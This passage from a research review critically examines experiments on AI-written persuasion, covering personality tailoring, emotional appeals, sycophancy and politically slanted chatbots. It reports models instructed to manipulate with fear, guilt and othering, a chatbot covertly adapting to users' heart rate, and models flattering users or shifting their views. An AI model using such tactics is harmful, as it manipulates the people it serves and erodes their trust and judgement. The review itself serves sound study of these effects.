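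The "when" position is reasonable, but it is hard to refute unless its supporters specify the conditions in advance. Otherwise, they can attribute any null result to the wrong kind of data or too little personalisation. In *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, Teeny and Matz (2026) begin to specify these conditions by classifying studies according to the source and type of personal information, the complexity of the tailoring and how the message is delivered. Delivery could matter a good deal, since a live conversation gives a model more chances to use personal information than a single text does.

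Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), an account of that review based on an interview with Teeny, reports as the common theme of existing research that individualised messages perform better. This overstates the evidence for tailoring, because the largest experiments with a generic comparison found no advantage, and many of the experiments that favoured tailoring had no generic message. Pooling studies hasn't settled the question so far, because *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalisation.

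### Fixing the content and varying the style

Whether matching works might depend on whether the model stays on topic. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) tested this in three studies with 618 Chinese participants, reported in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (*Frontiers in Psychiatry*). GPT-4 wrote pairs of messages for people high and low in a trait. Participants judged which message was more persuasive, which made them feel more positive and which made them more likely to act.

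The first study, with 189 people, matched messages about flu vaccination and smartwatches to openness or conscientiousness. Only one of the four combinations of topic and trait worked. Conscientious people preferred the conscientious vaccine message more than other people did, by 0.64 to 0.72 standard deviations. The researchers found a likely reason for the failures in the smartwatch messages, where tailoring had changed the argument as well as the style, probably for the worse. The version for people low in openness described health monitoring and payments, while the version for open people presented the watch as art and self-expression.

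In the second study, with 219 new participants, Xu and colleagues told GPT-4 which features every version had to mention. Matching effects now appeared in nearly all comparisons, mostly between 0.32 and 0.45 standard deviations. The third study used the same method with 210 people and five new topics, including a music festival and bottled water, and found significant matching effects in 16 of 18 comparisons. The 18 comparisons came from six pairs of messages with three questions each, so their results overlap heavily.

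Fixing the content is a sensible precaution, but these studies don't establish that it caused the difference in results. Xu and colleagues compared separate samples instead of randomly assigning people to fixed or free content. With about 90 people on each side of a comparison, the first study would miss a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations roughly one time in three. The only effect it found was also larger than any in the second study. Splitting participants into "high" and "low" halves also discards information, because someone just above the middle counts the same as someone at the extreme.

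Argyle and colleagues found that tailored messages had no measurable advantage over generic ones. Differences in content can't easily explain this result, because tailoring changed the style of the messages but mostly kept the argument. When the researchers had a model summarise each message's main argument in a sentence, the summaries of generic and tailored messages largely overlapped.

Xu and colleagues also found that some framings suited a topic regardless of who was reading, which may matter more to a sender than their other finding. Participants as a whole preferred the extravert message for the music festival, by 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations from the midpoint of the scale, and the agreeable message for disaster donations, by about 0.5. For bottled water, which the researchers had chosen as a neutral topic, participants showed no clear preference.

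A matching effect can therefore exist even when tailoring would be a mistake. The largest matching effect in the third study was 0.68 standard deviations, which puts the less extraverted half of participants at most about 0.34 below the average. For the festival, they would still be at least 0.3 standard deviations on the extravert side of the midpoint. Introverts liked the extravert message less than extraverts did, but on average they still preferred it to the one written for them, so the organisers should send it to everyone. Similarly, if almost every resident sees a river wall as a matter of responsibility, the council can send everyone one letter that appeals to responsibility, without testing their personalities.

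The slopes in Matz and colleagues' paired comparisons have the same problem. A slope shows that preferences vary with personality, but not that people at opposite ends of a personality trait prefer different advertisements.

### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because they measure different outcomes, and people can notice that a message fits them without being more persuaded by it. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, readers of accurately tailored messages were 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to say the message would appeal to someone somewhat similar to them, but the tailored messages did not change their attitudes more. Matz and colleagues' preregistered sub-study also found an effect on ratings but not on what people would pay, although the sub-study was too small to rule out a modest effect on payment.

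Carrella and colleagues defend the use of ratings by citing a study in which anti-vaping advertisements that people had rated as more persuasive later made participants less susceptible to vaping. This is good evidence that ratings can identify better advertisements, but weaker evidence that a rating difference of 0.03 points, from changing a message's style to suit one trait, changes attitudes at all.

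The comparison message matters at least as much. On NATO, accurate tailoring moved attitudes by 5.62 points, false tailoring by 0.96, and the generic message by 8.37. Without the generic message, tailoring would have appeared to make the message almost six times as effective. Most of the positive results on personality come from experiments that didn't include a generic message.

Generic messages also differ in quality. Matz and colleagues asked ChatGPT only for a short advertisement, while Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to choose its arguments, tone and style to be as persuasive as possible. Messages of the second kind are harder to improve on. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) report three preregistered experiments with 4,829 people in which generic model-written messages shifted attitudes even on polarised policies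 such as a carbon tax.

The profiles in these experiments were mostly accurate because they came from self-reports. In Matz and colleagues' last sub-study, personality scores correlated at .88 on average with scores from months earlier. It was harder to work out from a profile what would persuade the reader. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what demographic groups believe, or treat every member of a group as typical, which produces stereotyped messages. Using a measured trait might avoid some of this guesswork. None of these experiments compared attitude change from messages a model wrote using a measured personality profile with attitude change from a strong generic message, so Teeny and Matz's main hypothesis remains open.

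A more detailed profile doesn't necessarily produce a better text. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT several traits at once, it wrote a sentence for each trait instead of one coherent message, so they went back to using a single trait.

Small samples explain the large positive results better than they explain the null ones. In the Rome comparison, with roughly 150 people per group, an effect had to exceed about 0.23 standard deviations to be significant, so a significant estimate was likely to be too high. In a more precise test, where the same people rated both versions, the advantage fell from 0.43 to 0.24 points and from $117 to $58. This drop is what we would expect if the first estimates were inflated, although seeing both versions may also have changed how people judged them.

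By contrast, Hackenburg and Margetts had enough participants to detect the effect that earlier research would predict. In Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues' meta-analysis, matching a message to people's motives beat a generic message by the equivalent of about 5 points. That advantage is well outside the confidence interval for GPT-4's demographic tailoring.

All the AI-written messages in these experiments came from GPT-4 or older models. Newer models may be better at inferring what matters to a reader, but they also write better generic messages, so the added effect of tailoring may not grow.

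## Experiments that vary the emotion in a message

An emotional message can affect readers in three separate ways. It can make them feel an emotion such as fear, pity or hope. It can help or hinder their judgement of the argument, for instance by making them miss a flaw they would otherwise have spotted. And it can change their minds or their behaviour. The council's letter about a breach at night could frighten a resident so much that she never asks whether another metre of wall would have prevented it. If she still votes against the levy because she can't spare £40, the letter has frightened her and weakened her judgement without persuading her.

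Most experiments with AI-written text have found clearer effects on people's feelings than on their opinions or actions. There is less evidence on judgement, but it gives some reason for concern.

### The same argument with more or less emotion

Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, tested whether emotion makes an argument more convincing when the content stays the same. They collected 250 pairs of arguments in English and German, mostly from parliamentary debates. Both arguments in a pair supported the same position, but only one was emotional. GPT-4o then wrote a calmer version of the emotional argument and a more emotional version of the calm one. Raters checked 50 of the rewrites and gave them an average score of 4.5 out of 5 for preserving the content.

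Five people judged which argument was more convincing in each original pair and in three altered versions of it. Their ranking stayed the same in 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the source of the arguments. Whether emotion helped or hurt in the other cases also depended on the source. In the parliamentary debates, it helped more often than it hurt, by about 8 percentage points. In arguments from an online portal, it helped and hurt equally often (about 18% each). In a set of German arguments about health, law, finance and politics, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%. Chen and Eger suggest that these topics call for factual evidence, which makes emotion less useful or even harmful.

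Some of these changes probably had nothing to do with emotion, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Chance changes can also look like an effect in one direction, because a change counts as emotion helping if the reader first preferred the emotional argument and as emotion hurting if the reader first preferred the calm one. So if the emotional speeches in parliament were simply better speeches, chance would produce some of the 8-point difference. Researchers could measure how much by asking people to judge the same unaltered pair twice. Until someone does this, the 38% to 46% of rankings that changed is best read as an upper estimate of how often emotion mattered.

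Chen and Eger also asked 11 language models to make the same judgements. The models' overall rates were similar to people's, but their predictions for individual arguments were no better than chance or only slightly better. A campaign could not rely on these models to choose which arguments to make more emotional.

### Emotion and the detection of bad arguments

Emotion might help a weak argument more than a strong one, if it stops readers from noticing the flaws. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) tested this with fallacies, which are errors of reasoning such as attacking the speaker instead of the argument. They had eight models add one of six emotions to short fallacious arguments, using a personal story, a mental picture, vivid description or loaded words. In one example of loaded words, a model changed a claim that people "don't like" K-pop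 to say that they "hate" it.

Human raters checked 200 of the results and found that the models had increased the emotional appeal in 94% of cases and preserved the fallacy in 89%. However, the raters saw a different emotion from the intended one in 74% of cases.

For the main study, the researchers used 200 original arguments and 800 emotional versions. They kept four of the models and dropped vivid description, which often disrupted the reasoning. Three people with higher education read each argument, named the fallacy if they saw one, chose the emotion they felt most strongly and rated how convincing the argument was. The table shows the results by technique. The detection score (macro F1) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how accurately readers identified the types of fallacy. The last column gives convincingness in standard deviations from the average rating.

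| Version | Detection score | Convincingness |
|---|---|---|
| Original argument | 0.563 | −0.031 |
| Mental picture added | 0.505 | 0.012 |
| Loaded words | 0.473 | −0.072 |
| Personal story added | 0.468 | 0.096 |

On average, the emotional versions reduced the detection score by 14.5% and increased convincingness by only 0.04 standard deviations. Loaded words show most clearly that emotional language can impair readers' judgement without persuading them. Readers were 16% worse at identifying the fallacies in these versions, yet they found them slightly less convincing than the originals. Most arguments in the study were very weak, and 59% of all ratings were the lowest possible. Emotion might add more to an argument that people already find plausible.

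The fall in detection may be smaller than it seems, because when a model accidentally changed the fallacy, a reader who correctly named the new one still counted as wrong. Such changes affected 11% of texts in the earlier check. The rate was probably lower in the main study, because the researchers had selected models and techniques that preserved the reasoning, but these changes could still account for part of the 14.5% fall.

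Another problem is that all the arguments contained a fallacy. The share that readers labelled as fallacious fell from about 91% to 86% when a model added emotion. Emotion may have made readers worse at telling good arguments from bad ones, or more lenient towards every argument. The study would have needed sound arguments as well to separate the two explanations.

Detection also varied with the emotion readers reported. Scores were 0.528 for enjoyment, 0.437 for no particular emotion, 0.337 for sadness and 0.283 for fear. Chen and colleagues suggest that fear and sadness impair reasoning. But missing the flaw in an alarming argument could also cause fear, since the reader then has more reason to be afraid.

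In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. People who saw explanations followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations made people slower and worse at distinguishing correct predictions from incorrect ones. The researchers varied persuasiveness in general, so these results don't isolate the effect of emotion.

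### Health warnings and letters from the future

Chang, Cai and Zhao (2025), in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, tested emotional health messages on 480 American smokers. ChatGPT wrote messages of about 500 words on five lesser-known effects of smoking, including blindness and hip fractures, in either a sombre or a humorous tone. A control group read an essay about how tobacco grows. Compared with the control group, smokers who read the health messages thought they were more likely to suffer these effects, but they did not report significantly stronger intentions to quit. Smokers found the source more credible when the author was labelled as a group of human experts instead of an AI, but the label changed nothing else the researchers measured.

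The higher sense of risk may come from the health facts rather than the tone, because the essay on tobacco plants contained no health information. As Chang and colleagues describe it, the instruction to ChatGPT specified the health effects and the tone but did not ask for an efficacy statement. Such statements tend to make fear appeals more effective.

*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with a better comparison, because all participants read about the same two possible versions of 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. The participants were 1,654 American parents. One group read a formal report. Another read letters that GPT-4 wrote in the voice of someone living in 2050. The third read letters that GPT-4 wrote as if the parent's own child had sent them, using the child's name, age, gender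 and location.

Afterwards, parents rated their support for a package of climate policies and decided whether to give a $0.50 bonus to a reforestation charity. The table compares each kind of letter with the report; 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Outcome | Letters from a stranger | Letters from the parent's child |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy with people in 2050 | +0.63 (0.47 to 0.79) | +0.54 (0.37 to 0.71) |
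| Policy support, 1 to 7 | −0.01 (−0.20 to 0.18) | −0.05 (−0.25 to 0.14) |
| Share who donated, percentage points | +3 (−2 to 9) | +4 (−2 to 10) |
| Perceived likelihood of the better future, 1 to 7 | −0.42 (−0.62 to −0.21) | −0.30 (−0.51 to −0.09) |

The letters increased empathy but had no detectable effect on policy support or donations. Tailoring them to the parent's own child made no significant difference either, which is surprising because few messages seem more personal than one from your own child. The letters also didn't significantly change how much fear, hope or guilt parents felt about climate change, so the experiment mainly tests empathy.

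The letters made the better future seem less likely, which may have had an unintended effect. A parent who thinks success is out of reach has less reason to support a costly policy, and efficacy statements are meant to solve this problem. Powdthavee and colleagues did not preregister this analysis, so this explanation is a hypothesis to test in another experiment.

The analysis also left out many participants because, as planned, it included only parents who had gone through both futures. Of the 2,422 parents who passed the quality checks, it included 659 in the report group, 515 in the group with a stranger's letters and 480 in the group with a child's letters. If the three groups started out equal in size, about 82% finished the report, but only 64% finished the stranger's letters and 59% the child's. Parents who finished the letters may have been unusually patient or interested in the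 climate, which could have inflated the effect on empathy. This selection is less likely to explain the null results, because interested parents should have made the letters look more effective.

### Emotional chatbots that ask for donations

A chatbot can respond to what people write, which might make its emotional appeals more effective than those in a fixed text. Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, built eight versions of a GPT-4o chatbot that raised money for a fictional wildlife charity. Each version used emotional or rational reasoning, an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, and an authoritative or submissive manner. The emotional versions told personal stories, for example, while the rational ones cited statistics. Each of 360 people in the EU and UK talked to one version for three minutes and then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

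Emotional and rational chatbots raised similar amounts, with no significant difference. But many people may not have noticed which kind they were talking to. In a separate test with 193 people, 74% correctly identified the style of reasoning overall, but only 38% and 49% did so for the two rational, pessimistic versions. Statistics about dying animals may seem emotional even when a chatbot presents them drily.

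Pessimism had clearer effects. People who talked to a pessimistic chatbot were in a worse mood afterwards and rated it as less trustworthy (by 0.22 points) and less competent (by 0.37 points). Even so, they tended to donate slightly more. Genç and colleagues suggest that people may have donated to relieve their bad mood, as one theory of helping predicts, but the study did not test this.

The donation result is weak evidence. It was on the border of statistical significance (p = .05), and the chatbot's attitude accounted for only about 1% of the variation in donations. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and this was one of three contrasts they tested. Participants also gave away virtual money, so donating cost them nothing. Still, the result shows why a sender shouldn't use trust to measure success, since a message can make people think less of its source without reducing what they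 give.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) includes a strategy based on regret, in which a chatbot leads people to imagine how they would feel if they failed to act.

### Fear and guilt among manipulative cues

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studied emotional appeals among other manipulative cues. Its nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. A third of participants read cards that favoured one side of a choice. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. The researchers also told the model to use manipulative cues in half of these conversations, and not to deceive people or invent misinformation in the other half.

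The researchers looked for eight cues, which they regard as threats to a person's ability to deliberate:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- othering and maligning, which means portraying other people as outsiders or attacking them
- doubt about the person's environment
- doubt about the person's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

A language model searched for these cues in the conversations about public policy. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they had not. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and othering and maligning were the most common.

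More cues did not consistently produce more success. In public policy, the two versions of the chatbot did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or got them to sign a petition or donate. In finance, the version with instructions to manipulate strengthened the existing views of more people. In health, it was better at persuading people who had held the opposite view. The researchers assigned people to the versions at random, so these comparisons are their best evidence on whether manipulation helps. But the instructions may have changed more than the cues, so even a clear difference would not show which cue was responsible.

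To examine individual cues, Akbulut and colleagues correlated the presence of each cue in a conversation with what the person did afterwards:

| Cue in the conversation | Link with the outcome |
|---|---|
| Appeals to fear or guilt | Less change in belief and behaviour towards the chatbot's goal |
| Othering and maligning | More change in belief |
| Doubt about the person's environment | More change in belief |

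These results come from a revised analysis. The researchers found an error in how they had filtered the data, so summaries of the original version may differ.

The negative link for fear and guilt doesn't show that these appeals backfire. A chatbot may use fear more when a person keeps disagreeing, so fear would be linked to failure even if it helped a little. The positive links have the same problem, since it may be easier for a chatbot to attack a group that the person already dislikes. The researchers also tested many combinations of cue and outcome without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the links are probably due to chance. To measure the effect of each cue, an experiment would have to assign individual cues at random.

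Participants in India were more likely than those in the UK and US to commit money or agree to act in the health and policy experiments, although the conversations strengthened fewer of their beliefs. Counting only changed opinions would therefore have understated how much the Indian participants did.

### A chatbot that responds to heart rate and pupil size

In the studies above, the model had at most the reader's own words to judge how the reader felt. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) also gave a chatbot physical signals. Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion the person held. In two of them, the model received the measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. The researchers told participants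 about this only after the second conversation, so the model used the measurements secretly in one conversation and with the person's knowledge in the other.

Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the measurements and 2.33 without them. Across all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had the measurements, or about 9.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale. That would be a very large effect for tailoring, but with so few people, the confidence interval runs from about 1 to 18 points on the same scale, and the estimate is probably too high.

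After participants learned about the sensors, the difference in rated persuasiveness shrank from 1.42 to 0.33 points. Knowing about the sensors may have made people more sceptical, but the disclosure always came halfway through the session, so the cause could also be fatigue or familiarity with the chatbot. The effect on opinions did not differ significantly between the two halves.

The main comparison also changed two things at once, because only the version with measurements had instructions to adapt its tone. In a preliminary test, Wei and colleagues had four researchers judge whether the chatbot's replies adapted to emotion. They said yes in 99.6% of judgements when the model had both measurements and instructions, 15.1% with only instructions and 2.8% with only measurements.

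This doesn't show that the model read anyone's emotions correctly. A model given random heart rates might adapt its tone just as visibly, and its more varied or confident style might have impressed people. When the model had the measurements, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% when it didn't. A fairer test would give the chatbot each participant's own measurements in one group and a stranger's in the other, with the same instructions for both.

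### Why people who feel more also agree more

In several of these studies, people who felt more emotion were more convinced or more generous. Chen and colleagues found that readers who felt fear, enjoyment or sadness rated arguments about 0.3 standard deviations above average. Genç and colleagues found that each additional point of empathy with the charity's cause was associated with €1.89 more in donations. Powdthavee and colleagues found that each additional point of empathy with people in 2050 was associated with 0.52 points more support for climate policy.

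It is tempting to conclude that a message only has to make people feel more. The climate experiment allows a check on this. The stranger's letters increased empathy by 0.63 points, so if empathy caused support at the rate of 0.52, they should have increased support by

$$0.63 \times 0.52 \approx 0.33 \text{ points}$$

The actual change was −0.01, and the top of the confidence interval was only 0.18. Either empathy has a much smaller effect than the correlation suggests, or the letters also did something that reduced support.

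The first explanation seems more likely. Parents who already worry about the climate will probably feel more empathy for people in 2050 and also support climate policy, whatever they have just read. In the charity experiment, people answered the empathy questions after deciding what to give, so some may have reported feelings that fitted their decision.

The second explanation may still be partly right. The stranger's letters lowered the perceived likelihood of the better future by 0.42 points, and each point of likelihood was associated with 0.25 points of policy support. If that relationship is causal, the drop in likelihood would have reduced support by about 0.1 points, or a third of the expected gain.

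### How small an effect these experiments could detect

Larger experiments would have made the null results on opinions and actions more informative. The table gives the smallest effect that each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting, assuming Chang and colleagues divided participants evenly.

| Comparison | People on each side | Smallest detectable effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
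| Smoking messages against an essay on tobacco plants (Chang and colleagues) | 384 and 96 | 0.32 |
| Emotional against rational chatbot (Genç and colleagues) | 181 and 179 | 0.30 |
| Stranger's letters against a report (Powdthavee and colleagues) | 515 and 659 | 0.16 |

In Ng and colleagues' meta-analysis, emotional appeals had an average advantage of 0.105 standard deviations over factual ones. Reliably detecting an effect of that size takes about 1,450 people per group. The charity experiment had 180 per group, which gave it about a one in six chance of detecting such an effect.

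The climate experiment is the most informative of the three. Its confidence interval implies that the stranger's letters increased policy support by at most about 0.11 standard deviations. The interval excludes an effect as large as that of the average fear appeal in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis (0.29), but just includes the average advantage of emotional over factual messages. The null results therefore give no reason to think that models write less effective emotional appeals than people do. They fit the older finding that emotion usually adds little to a good factual message.

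### Differences between emotions

Averaging over all emotions could hide opposite effects. Among the readers of fallacious arguments, those who felt anger or disgust found the arguments significantly less convincing than those who felt no emotion, while those who felt fear, sadness or enjoyment found them more convincing. Greschner and Klinger (2024), cited by Chen and colleagues, similarly found that German arguments were more convincing when they evoked joy or pride and less convincing when they evoked anger. This evidence is correlational too. People often get angry at an argument because they disagree with it, so their anger may result from not being convinced.

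The political evidence is especially thin. Chen and Eger used parliamentary speeches, but they treated emotion as a single quantity and asked which argument was more convincing, not what readers thought of the policy. None of the experiments above randomly assigned people to political messages that differed only in how much anger or hope a model had put into them, though campaigns often use both emotions. The older research on anger found an effect on behaviour but no reliable effect on attitudes, so a useful experiment would need to measure both. It would also need to check that the angry message made people angry.

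## Experiments on agreeing with what people already believe

A sender who knows what someone already thinks can use it in two ways. One is to confirm the belief, either to strengthen it or to win the person's trust. The other is to start from the belief in order to change it. If the resident who worries about pensioners raised the levy with a chatbot, its opponents would want the chatbot to agree and give her more reasons, while the council would want it to answer her objection. (Moral reframing in conversation also starts from the person, but from their values instead of their opinion.)

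### How often models side with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, tested how sycophantic six models are when a user merely states a belief. They wrote 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle, and gave each prompt to each model ten times. Every prompt stated a belief and asked a yes-or-no question about it. Half of the prompts also included an instruction to focus on evidence either for or against the belief. Because each belief also appeared in its opposite form, a model that ignored these cues would match them half the time.

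With only a stated belief, the models sided with the user in 43% to 57% of answers, depending on the topic. With an explicit instruction, they followed it in 63% to 84%. Suppose that some answers follow the cue and the rest match it half the time by chance. The share that follow the cue is then

$$2 \times (\text{match rate} - 0.5)$$

By this estimate, a stated belief determined at most about one answer in seven, while an instruction determined between a quarter and two thirds of answers. Models differed in how often they followed instructions, from 59% of answers for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84% for Gemini 3 Pro.

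Tests that require a yes or no answer miss milder forms of agreement, such as praise or choosing sources that fit the user's views. *AI Pandering* (2026) looked for these in longer conversations, using language models to play users who hinted at their politics without stating them. ChatGPT and Grok moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, and they recommended different news sources to users with different politics. Training can also increase this tendency. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), models trained to sound friendlier cast doubt on the moon landing and on Hitler's death.

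### What agreement does to people

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people that tested whether a chatbot's agreement strengthens people's opinions. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked briefly with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their view, another with one that questioned it, and a third with one that had no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

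Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their certainty, while disagreeable ones did the reverse. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, but rated the disagreeable ones as highly biased. People may therefore not notice when a chatbot presents only their own side.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the person's view, and others only agreed or disagreed. The effects on extremity and certainty came from one-sided facts, while validation explained how much people enjoyed the conversation. This suggests that telling the resident worried about pensioners "you're right" would please her, but giving her a list of new reasons would do more to harden her opposition.

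In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in spoken conversations. Most of their 616 British participants talked with GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes. A second model judged the chatbot sycophantic in 87% to 98% of conversations, depending on its instructions. People in those conversations felt that it agreed with them more and found it more persuasive, but their opinions did not change more.

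That null result could hide opposite shifts that cancelled out. If flattery strengthened existing views, it would push feminists one way and critics of feminism the other. A more relevant test found that the link between flattery and opinion did not depend significantly on people's starting views, and the estimate pointed towards milder opinions, not stronger ones. But only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked sycophancy, and sycophancy was not randomly assigned, so this is much weaker evidence than the experiments by Rathje and colleagues.

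*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) did assign agreement at random, and its result is harder to reconcile with those experiments. In the study, 1,983 American adults described their position on an issue they cared about, then discussed it with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed. Participants' own positions were not detectably more or less extreme after agreement than after disagreement. Most participants probably started near the top of the scale, because they were rating a summary of a view they had just written. This could hide any strengthening, but it can't explain why disagreement didn't weaken their views, which had plenty of room to move down. Perhaps people hold firmer views on issues they choose themselves.

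Arguing for one's own view with an AI doesn't necessarily strengthen that view. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who argued for their own side with an AI partner moved further towards the opposite side than people who did a comparison task without AI (d = 0.43).

Agreement can also affect how people judge their own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. According to their 2025 preprint, people who received sycophantic replies about a personal conflict thought they were more in the right. The effect was about twice as large when they read a reply to an imagined dilemma (β = 2.07) as when they discussed a real conflict of their own (β = 1.03).

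In the imagined dilemmas, the other reply agreed with most human judges that the user was in the wrong. The larger figure therefore combines the effects of hearing "you're right" and hearing "you're wrong", much as studies of tailoring often combine the benefit of a match with the harm of a mismatch. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) deals with this problem by adding a neutral AI that presents several perspectives.

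Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* reports that participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic replies as more trustworthy and of higher quality. But overly obvious flattery can reduce trust. Sun's *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) tested 224 people, varying whether a chatbot complimented them and whether it adapted its position to theirs. Adapting increased trust when the chatbot's tone was neutral but reduced it when the chatbot was complimentary.

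### Chatbots with a political slant

A chatbot with a fixed political slant agrees with some users and contradicts others. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, assigned 299 American Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Participants first used it to learn about two obscure topics, one that liberals usually support and one that conservatives usually support. The table shows how the slanted versions changed opinions compared with the neutral one, measured in log-odds. Positive numbers mean a more conservative shift, and asterisks mark significant effects.

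| Topic usually supported by | Participants | Liberal chatbot | Conservative chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Democrats | −0.85* | 0.98* |
| Conservatives | Republicans | −0.79* | 0.19 |
| Liberals | Democrats | 0.01 | 1.44* |
| Liberals | Republicans | 0.20 | 1.42* |

A figure of 0.98 means the odds of a more conservative shift were about 2.7 times as high. Chatbots on the opposing side changed participants' opinions in three of four cases, and chatbots on the participant's own side did so in two. In those two cases, liberal chatbots made Democrats less favourable to a conservative topic, and conservative chatbots made Republicans less favourable to a liberal one.

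In a second task, participants acted as a mayor and divided money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare, then revised their budget after talking to the chatbot. Chatbots of both slants shifted the budgets. Democrats who talked to a conservative chatbot, for example, moved 5.7% of the money out of education and added 5.5% to veterans' services.

Models can also influence people without being told to take sides. The three models in *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump unprompted, and after five exchanges voters leaned more towards Biden. Frantzi and colleagues gave one version of their chatbot no position on feminism, and it still moved opinions by 0.37 points on a 0 to 10 scale towards the view that feminism has not gone far enough. A version instructed to hold that view moved them by 0.96 points, while one instructed to hold the opposite view moved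 them by only 0.38 the other way. When arguing for the opposite view, the chatbot gave evidence less often and changed the subject more. The model's own leaning may explain this, but there may also be fewer good arguments for that side.

In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, only 54% of participants with a slanted chatbot recognised its bias, and those who did were influenced about as much as the others. This comparison was small and not randomised. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) provides a better test of whether suspicion helps people resist persuasion. In this experiment, ChatGPT argued with 2,144 Americans against an economic misconception each of them held. Before the conversation, some read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party.

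Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0 to 4 scale without a warning and by 0.86 with the strongest warning, which therefore reduced persuasion by 28%. The warning reduced persuasion whether or not the misconception fitted the person's party. Warned participants wrote more and argued back more, so they did not simply stop listening. Some of the fall in every group may be regression to the mean, because the researchers selected people who had just endorsed the misconception, but this doesn't affect the difference between groups.

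### Real strengthening and the end of the scale

Supporters can seem hard to persuade only because they are already near the top of the scale, which is known as a ceiling effect. Suppose supporters of the levy start evenly spread between 80 and 100 points, and a letter would raise everyone's support by 10. Those who start above 90 can gain only 5 points on average, so the measured effect among supporters is 7.5 points instead of 10. Residents in the middle would show the full 10, and the council might wrongly conclude that the letter works better on them. A control group doesn't correct for this, although it does correct for regression to the mean.

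Fisher and colleagues suggest that a ceiling effect explains why conservative chatbots didn't make Republicans more favourable to conservative topics. They suggest a different ceiling effect for liberal topics, where the liberal chatbot had little to add because the neutral one had already moved both parties in a liberal direction.

The budget task gives better evidence of real strengthening, because most budgets can still shift in either direction. Chatbots that shared the participant's politics produced significantly different changes from the neutral chatbot in all four spending areas, for both parties. However, the largest average changes in each party came from opposing chatbots, so the figures don't support Fisher and colleagues' claim that people shifted more when the chatbot shared their politics.

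Frantzi and colleagues found that people who initially disagreed with the pro-feminist chatbot changed their views more, with each point of initial distance adding about 0.25 points of change. This finding is ambiguous in the same way. Opponents may have heard more arguments that were new to them, but they also had more room to change. AI's larger advantage over human persuaders among people who start out less favourable could have a similar cause.

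Researchers can test whether existing beliefs have strengthened by measuring outcomes other than agreement. Rathje and colleagues measured certainty, which can increase even when a person already agrees completely. Researchers can also measure action, which in some conversation experiments rose most among existing supporters.

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), 19.3% of trials ended with a belief that had moved against the AI's stance. This probably wasn't all backlash, because people misread the stance in about 10% of trials and some of the remaining changes were probably due to chance.

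### Answering a person's own reasons

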